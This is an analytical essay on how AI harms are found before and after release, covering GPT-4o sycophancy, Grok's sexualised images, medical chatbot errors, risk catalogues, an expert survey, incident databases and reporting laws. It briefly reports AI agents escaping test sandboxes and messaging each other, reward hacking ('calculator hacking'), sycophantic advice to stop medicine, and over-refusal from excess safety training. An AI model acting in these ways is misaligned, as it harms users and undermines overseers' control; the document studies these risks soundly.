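Some harms build up too gradually to be seen in any single conversation. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, in which the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A lonely user might press thumbs-up every evening but be lonelier after six months because talking to the chatbot has replaced talking to friends.

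Suppose that each evening with a chatbot makes a user 1% less likely to phone a friend the next day, and that the effect accumulates. If the chance starts at 50%, it falls to 49.5% after one evening. By the formula for the size of a trial, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each arm to detect that. After 180 evenings, the chance would be

0.5 × 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 8%,

and about 15 people in each arm would be enough. The numbers are invented, and a real effect might level off long before that. But they show that slow harms need not be undetectable before release. The difficulty is that the trial takes six months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

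The Kenyan clinics provide a real example of a gradual effect. In a parallel study, clinical officers said they had lost confidence in the tool after it gave them unsuitable answers, such as recommending an unavailable drug. Agweyu and colleagues think this helps explain why the officers ignored so much good advice. A reviewer examining one of the bad answers would see a minor mistake but could not see its effect on later consultations.

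Collective harms arise when many people act on answers that would be harmless, or even good, if only one person followed them. Suppose 1,000 farmers can grow either onions or carrots. Carrots always bring £300 a tonne, while onions bring £500 minus 40p for every farmer who grows them. When 400 farmers grow onions, the price is £340, so a chatbot gives good advice if it tells one carrot grower to switch. If all 600 carrot growers get this advice and follow it, the price of onions falls to £100. A tester who checked each answer against the current price would mark them all correct.

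A developer could simulate all 1,000 farmers, but only if somebody thought of it and knew roughly how prices respond. The harm is also hard to identify after release. If every farmer uses the chatbot, there are no unaffected farmers to compare them with, and the weather or imports might equally explain the bad year. Laboratory evidence is probably weakest for effects on whole markets, but field evidence is weak there too.

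A harm may be foreseeable even if nobody can demonstrate it in a test session. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. If the update made anyone dependent on ChatGPT, OpenAI neglected a harm it could have foreseen.

### What observers of real use cannot see

Many reports of harm have no comparison group. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 43 million people in the United States who ask a chatbot medical questions at least once a month. If one in a million of them had a stroke the day after asking, whatever the chatbot said, 43 strokes a month would follow these conversations without being caused by them. A journalist who heard about one of these strokes would have no easy way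 to tell whether bad advice played a part.

Stories of chatbots saving people are just as hard to interpret. Draelos and colleagues mention an elderly man whom ChatGPT falsely reassured during a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, and another man whom it reportedly saved by sending him to an emergency department. Such stories show what can happen, but not whether chatbots do more harm than good.

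Observers often don't know the number of uses either. By March 2026, X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, while xAI told the privacy commissioner's office that it had no reliable way to count harmful images made in its separate Grok app. That count covers only posts that people reported and X agreed to remove, so it is a poor measure of how many images existed. Samples can give a rough idea of the trend. The nonprofit AI Forensics examined over 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. By mid-January, the share in its samples was close to 10%, though many of the images counted in both periods may have been lawful.

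Much of the evidence is private. Anyone could see what the @Grok account posted in public threads, but images from the separate app were visible to others only if the user shared a link. Conversations with ordinary chatbots are usually even less visible. Draelos and colleagues point out that after a medical catastrophe, hardly anyone will search through the patient's chatbot history. They avoided this problem by asking four chatbots 222 typical patients' questions and having doctors judge the answers. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The test let them count every answer, but it did not measure harm to actual patients.

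Studies in real clinics can also leave out the most dangerous cases. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in which a Google system questioned 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff first excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and a doctor supervised every conversation. These precautions were sensible, but because of them the study could not show how the system would handle an emergency. Strong field studies are also rare. In a review that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, only 19 of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine were randomised trials that followed real-world use.

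People may already have been harmed by the time there is good evidence of a risk. OpenAI could replace the flattering model within days, but X and xAI could not undo the spread of the images, because removing a post doesn't stop people from reposting copies. Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises* reports that a Canadian child protection centre identified 65 cases in which Grok had sexualised or exploited children, some of whom the authorities already knew as victims of abuse. It adds that The New York Times found more than 75 previously flagged abuse images on X in the first half of 2026.

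### Are any of these harms unforeseen?

None of these cases clearly belongs in the unforeseen group. The closest is calculator hacking. OpenAI had not anticipated it, but the company's audit later detected it in a simulation that used only older conversations.

So few cases do not show that unforeseen harms are rare. Hindsight makes most harms look more foreseeable than they were, because people who search years of warnings can usually find one that fits. If researchers have described 1,000 possible harms and ten happen, a critic can accuse the developer of neglecting all ten, although nobody could have tested equally hard for all 1,000. The impossibility of testing equally for everything is a poor excuse in the Grok case, since other developers were already refusing such requests, and in the GPT-4o case, since OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy. It would be a better excuse for a harm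 that had appeared only in an obscure paper.

Unforeseen harms are also harder to notice after release. Companies and regulators mostly count kinds of harm they already have names for, and users can report only what they recognise as harm. Before anyone had written about sycophancy, the hospital would probably have recorded that the man with the tablets stopped his medicine, and nobody would have asked what he had been reading.

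## Risk catalogues and expert surveys, and the case for updating them

Doctors and testers can usually ask about a danger only after someone has described and named it. Risk catalogues collect these descriptions. MIT's repository also seems relevant to when risks appear, because it lists nearly five times as many risks after deployment as before it. Whether that ratio reflects when risks actually appear depends on how the researchers arrived at it.

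### How researchers built the MIT repository

Slattery and colleagues copied the 1,725 risks from documents that proposed a general way of classifying AI risks. They searched for these documents in April 2024, using a large index of academic papers and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. Two of the team screened the titles and abstracts, helped by a program that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising papers first. The team then followed citations to and from the chosen documents, and asked the people who wrote them and other experts what was missing. They excluded documents about a single industry or a single kind of risk, and anything not in English.

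To sort the risks, the team started with existing schemes and changed them when risks didn't fit. The scheme for causes and timing comes from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the one for types of harm comes from a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and others. The harm scheme now has seven areas divided into 24 subdomains, and the team assigned 1,506 of the 1,725 risks to it. Only one person sorted each risk, and the team acknowledges that it has not formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way, so small differences between categories mean little.

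### What the timing figures count

The team classified 62% of the risks as occurring after deployment and 13% as occurring before it. The other 25% could occur at either time or have no stated time. For example, generative models consume electricity and water during both training and use.

These percentages reflect how often documents mention risks. If twenty documents mention faked intimate images and one mentions the theft of a half-trained model, the repository gains twenty post-deployment entries and one pre-deployment entry, however often either happens. Slattery and colleagues say the right balance would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not study. They also suggest the imbalance may be a weakness of the literature, because heavy attention to risks after deployment could hide threats from development. Of the 74 documents, 69 describe at least one risk after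 deployment and 46 describe at least one before it, so most authors see some danger before release, even if they write less about it.

The ratio also depends on what "deployment" means. Yampolskiy did not define it, so the team took it to mean use by end users and not only by developers. By that definition, the July attack on Hugging Face happened before deployment. Counting internal use as deployment could change the ratio, even with the same documents.

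The largest group of entries, 18% of the total, describes harm that people cause on purpose after release. Another 14% describes unintended harm that AI systems cause after release. Developers already test for both kinds of danger before release.

The first edition, from 2024, contained 777 risks from 43 documents. It put 65% of them after deployment and 10% before. If the team kept its original labels, then about 15% of the 948 risks it has added since then occur before deployment:

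(0.13 × 1,725 − 0.10 × 777) / 948 ≈ 0.15.

The additions therefore focus somewhat more on development. But they come from only 31 documents, and a few long ones could account for the difference.

### A catalogue that includes remedies

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) list both AI risks and measures that might reduce them. They wrote for people who draft technical standards and codes of practice, particularly under the EU AI Act, and put the catalogue in the public domain so that anyone could copy its wording. Each entry describes either a measure or a "risk source", which is roughly a hazard. They group the entries by topic but don't match measures to risks, so readers have to work out which measures suit which risks.

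Their chapter on cybersecurity warns that an AI system may exploit flaws or mistakes in software to escape the closed environment in which its developer is testing it. The chapter recommends isolating systems during tests and giving them only the permissions they need, including for network connections. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped in this way. Researchers had described the hazard long before it harmed anyone outside a laboratory, which counts against the claim that people can detect such risks only in use. But describing it in a catalogue did not prevent the attack.

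Gipiškis and colleagues also note that measures meant to reduce risks can cause new problems. For example, too much safety training may lead a model to refuse harmless requests. They label many measures "experimental" because researchers know little about their drawbacks.

They list sycophancy under bias and attribute it partly to training on people's ratings. The catalogue came out the year before OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o. The invented chatbot company could also have read this entry, but it would still have had to realise that a man who dislikes his tablets will like being told to stop taking them.

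### Objections to relying on a catalogue

A manager deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely and how serious each risk is. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository doesn't include likelihood, severity, or how risks combine. Leaving out combinations is a large omission, because 24 subdomains make 276 possible pairs. A chatbot that agrees too easily may be tolerable, and so may one that users trust too much, but a chatbot with both problems could be dangerous.

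No general catalogue could supply these figures for a particular product, since they depend on who will use it and for what. Gipiškis and colleagues leave that analysis to whoever is responsible for the system. A catalogue is useful earlier, when testers are deciding what to analyse.

Gaps in coverage are a more serious problem, because testers cannot estimate a risk they have never considered. The average framework in the repository covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range runs from 1 to 20. Using several frameworks helps if their gaps differ. If each one covered a random third of the subdomains, the chance that ten frameworks would all miss a particular subdomain would be

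(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

In reality, many frameworks have the same gaps. Only 7% of them cover risks from several AI systems interacting, so the chance that ten randomly chosen frameworks would all miss those risks is about

0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

The MIT team had good reason to combine dozens of frameworks. The 2024 edition of its catalogue had no subdomain for interacting AI systems, but the team had added one by the time OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in 2026.

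Another weakness is that the timing labels, which divide risks into those arising before and after deployment, simplify how developers now work, as Slattery and colleagues accept. Developers release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. For example, OpenAI trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before releasing it, but ChatGPT had already been available to the public for years. The sycophancy therefore arose before deployment of the update but after deployment of the product. The labels are good enough for searching a database but too crude to determine when a company should have run a test.

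Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and suggest that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they deal with each relevant one. But a company could write a reassuring paragraph under every heading without testing anything. Risk reports can also leave out a risk entirely, as X's reports to the EU did when none of them mentioned Grok as a risk.

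Gipiškis and colleagues defend checklists because engineers make mistakes and forget things. They recommend using checklists alongside experienced specialists and warn that their own list is incomplete. This is a sound defence of checklists as memory aids, but it doesn't show that a completed checklist is evidence of safety. A regulator who accepted one as evidence would encourage companies to focus on filling in forms.

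### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the repository's creators, tried to supply some of the missing estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the repository's 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

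For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make sensible and affordable efforts. Saeri and colleagues did not specify these efforts, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

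The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of these.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
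| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, that number fell to five, but all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining these figures into one probability of disaster, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but it would be only 10% if all 18 described the same event. The survey provides no way to choose between these figures or any value in between.

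The definition of catastrophe also makes the results sound more alarming than they are. A threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion equates one death with $100,000, which is far less than rich countries will usually spend to prevent one. An expert could therefore expect a financial catastrophe without expecting many people to die. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some estimates of current damage were already higher than that. They acknowledge that the levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

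The choice of experts may have raised the numbers too. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Such people may worry more than others, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Estimates for catastrophe by 2030 in forecasting tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments defined catastrophe more strictly, and one definition required 800 million deaths. The survey is also not fully independent of the catalogues, because Gipiškis and three of his co-authors are among its many authors, most of whom contributed as panelists.

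The ranking is probably more useful than the probabilities, but it changes with the question asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked all respondents to name the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, but it ranked twentieth by expected severity. The man who stopped taking his tablets belongs in this category, and a company that divided its testing budget by severity might have spent very little on testing chatbots for bad medical advice. Overreliance may mostly cause small harms to many people, which are hard to compare with a million deaths on a scale of one to five.

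The survey doesn't cover when each risk arises or whether testers could find it before release, so it can't settle whether AI risks appear only in real-world use. The experts assigned most responsibility for addressing the risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Someone could accept those judgments and still think that developers should spend their money on monitoring after release. To address the dispute directly, researchers would have to ask experts how likely a competent tester would be to detect each risk before release, and at what cost.

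### From a new behaviour to a new test

Entries in a catalogue can go out of date quickly. In 2024, Gipiškis and colleagues wrote that AI systems did not significantly help people make weapons, though they showed early signs of doing so. By 2025, several developers could no longer rule out such help. The statement may have been accurate in 2024, but a company that relied on it a year later would have been badly informed.

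A catalogue that keeps up with the models needs a routine, which might go as follows:

1. Someone notices a new behaviour or incident, in a test or in real use.
2. They describe it in enough detail for a stranger to design a test.
3. The people who maintain the catalogue check whether it already has such an entry, and either add one or widen an old one.
4. Developers turn the entry into a test and run it on their current models and on each new one.
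5. The maintainers revise the entry as models and their uses change, and developers retire tests that have stopped being informative.

Suppose the invented company learns what happened to the man with the tablets. It adds an entry for the risk that the chatbot may come to agree with people who want to stop their medicine, and builds a test with 400 simulated patients who complain for six weeks. The chatbot encourages 12 of them (3%) to stop. The company retrains it, and the second version encourages none of them to stop. The second version's true rate in such conversations is probably below 0.75%, by the 3/n rule.

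But the company has also let the second version manage prescriptions. A chatbot that gives in to a patient can now cancel his medicine as well as approve of his decision. The old test checks only what the chatbot writes, so it would miss a version that gives careful advice and then cancels the prescription anyway. The company therefore has to widen the entry from agreeing with a bad decision to acting on one, raise its severity estimate, and build a new test with a simulated pharmacy. If the catalogue kept only the original entry, the second version would look safer than the first, even though it might be more dangerous.

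After several more versions have passed the original test, the company might reasonably stop running all 400 conversations. It should keep the entry, and perhaps 50 of the conversations, because later training could bring the behaviour back. OpenAI found that calculator hacking became more common just when its forecast suggested the behaviour had almost disappeared, which is a reason not to drop an entry after one good result. A test can also stop working while the risk remains. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that test questions and answers sometimes end up in a model's training data, after which a good score proves very little. The company then needs a new test for the same risk.

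Other industries already use experience from real-world use to improve assessment before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a register of problems with medical devices, known as MAUDE. Weidinger and colleagues report that the register revealed failures linked to patients' race. These findings informed new guidelines on which groups should be represented when manufacturers test devices before sale. If manufacturers only monitored devices after sale, they would have to learn about the same kind of failure again with each new device.

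Car safety shows how a risk category can change. Weidinger and colleagues describe how engineers began to judge cars by their "crashworthiness", which at first concerned the people inside. In Europe, it later expanded to include pedestrians and cyclists. A car that protected its driver perfectly might do badly by the new standard, although it was no more dangerous to cyclists than before. Engineers could have measured that danger earlier, with a dummy and a test track, but they had not yet decided that it counted.

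Developers can also build tests from records of use. Weidinger and colleagues see promise in WildBench, a benchmark from the research institute AllenAI, and Clio, a system from Anthropic, which both draw on ordinary conversations with chatbots. Such tests should help a company notice common problems that its testers had not imagined, but they are less likely to help with dangers no user has yet encountered.

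### What incident databases miss

Several public databases record AI incidents. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database defines an incident as a case in which an AI system is implicated in causing harm or nearly causing it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares this database with others. The OECD's monitor also includes hazards, and the AIAAIC database includes controversies. The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts records from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity.

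An incident database can't show whether risks appear only in use. It collects events in which something went wrong or nearly did, mostly with systems already in use. If a laboratory corrects a fault before release, there is usually no harm or news story, so there may be no record. Counting the entries would therefore make testing look useless even if it prevented nine failures out of ten.

The database will also miss many of the failures that testing doesn't prevent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six conditions for an incident to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. The biases at these stages multiply. If a dramatic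 type of incident has a 90% chance of passing each stage and a quiet one has a 50% chance, the shares that reach the database are

0.9⁶ ≈ 53% and 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

The dramatic type would appear about 34 times as often even if both types were equally common. These percentages are invented, but the case of the man with the tablets would probably have failed at the first or second stage, because his doctors had no reason to suspect a chatbot.

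*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives an example of this problem. Its data come mainly from English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, and include no child's own account. Slow harms such as growing dependence seldom produce a single event that anyone would report, so the study probably undercounts them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built from media coverage overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world. A developer may therefore have a clean record only because nobody writes about it.

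Trends in reported incidents are no easier to interpret than totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers might price AI risks, points out that journalists report more incidents when the public is interested in AI. As AI becomes routine, they may lose interest in failures they would once have reported, so the number of reported incidents could fall while the number of injuries rises. Companies' own counts, by contrast, can rise without any increase in violations, because a company that invests in finding violations will find more of them.

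These biases matter less when developers use the databases to find possible harms than when they use them to estimate how often harms occur, because a single well-described incident is enough to justify a new test. A catalogue based only on incidents would still favour harms that make good stories, while one based on academic papers favours those that interest academics. Maintainers should draw on both, and on developers' test results, since each source may include risks that the others omit.

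Another limitation is that a report can take months to enter a database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). That is too slow to help in an emergency, and may be too slow for a developer that releases a new model every few months.

### Cost, labels and endless growth

Continuous updating costs money, mostly because developers have to run the tests again. Weidinger and colleagues report that when HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, was run once on 30 models in 2022, access to the commercial models cost $38,000, even though two companies waived their fees. The open models needed 20,000 hours of processing on specialised chips. If a developer had a separate test for each of the repository's 1,725 entries, and each test cost $1,000, checking each new version would cost about $1.7 million. The largest developers could easily afford that, but a start-up could not. Gipiškis and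 colleagues accept that small companies with low-risk models will not need every measure in their catalogue.

A developer wouldn't need 1,725 tests, because many entries describe the same danger in different words. Between the two editions, the number of risks in the repository more than doubled, but the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24. People seem mostly to be describing familiar kinds of risk. The team may also have fitted some new risks into old categories, which would make the list look more stable than it is.

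The repository has grown from 43 documents to 74. The team added 22 by March 2025 and another 9 by December, and has apparently not removed any. Fewer of the suggestions it receives are suitable, however. The team accepted half of the 44 documents that people recommended in the earlier period, but only 9 of the 78 in the later one. It reviews suggestions twice a year and records the date of each update. It has also promised to announce on its website if it stops maintaining the repository, which is sensible because readers could easily mistake an abandoned catalogue for a current one.

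Maintainers can limit a catalogue's growth by grouping similar cases. The AI Incident Database treats an event as a "variant" if its causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* proposes software that compares each new report with existing incidents and suggests which one it belongs to, so editors have less to read. But the software could hide a new kind of incident by grouping it with a familiar one, so an editor should still make the final decision.

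Inconsistent labels may be harder to deal with. The first edition of the repository's paper put the number of cases in the AI Incident Database at over 3,000. Two years later, MIT Sloan said the tracker, which uses the same database, had over 1,400. Most likely, the larger figure is a count of news reports and the smaller one a count of the incidents they describe, but a reader who compared the two might conclude that AI had become safer. Even a consistent label can be too vague to be useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions a case in which a chatbot insulted minorities, and the entry for it gave the cause as "distributional bias". That label is enough for counting similar cases but gives an engineer little help in preventing another.

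*The Agent Incident Registry* proposes a database with required fields for how an AI agent's failure came about. The four existing databases it compares either lack these fields or make them optional. More detailed records would be easier to turn into tests, but every new field makes old records harder to compare with new ones unless someone fills in the gaps. Maintainers could reduce the problem by keeping old labels alongside new ones, so that readers don't mistake a change of definition for a real change in incidents.

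This suggests that developers' tests, public catalogues and the main risk categories should be updated at different speeds. A developer should add a test for a dangerous new behaviour within days, because its next model may have the same fault. A public catalogue can wait for its half-yearly review, and its main categories should change only when enough risks no longer fit them. If maintainers revised everything continuously, readers couldn't tell whether the risks had changed or only the way the catalogue described them.

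### Legal duties to update and report

The law now requires some of this work. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. *Scheming in the wild* puts the Act's reporting deadlines at 2 to 15 days, and considers such mandatory schemes slow for emergencies too. Signatories to the Code of Practice must also repeat their risk assessment before a significant update. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the Code's third draft, which asked companies to reconstruct the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. Such reports would contain much of the information that public databases lack.

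California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of such an incident mainly covers catastrophic risks, stolen models and loss of control, so the case of the man with the tablets would almost certainly fall outside it.

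Under both laws, incident reports go to the authorities and not to the public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers to account if the records stay inside the companies. The same would be true if the records stayed inside a government office. How much these reporting duties improve risk catalogues will therefore depend on how much the authorities publish, and how soon.
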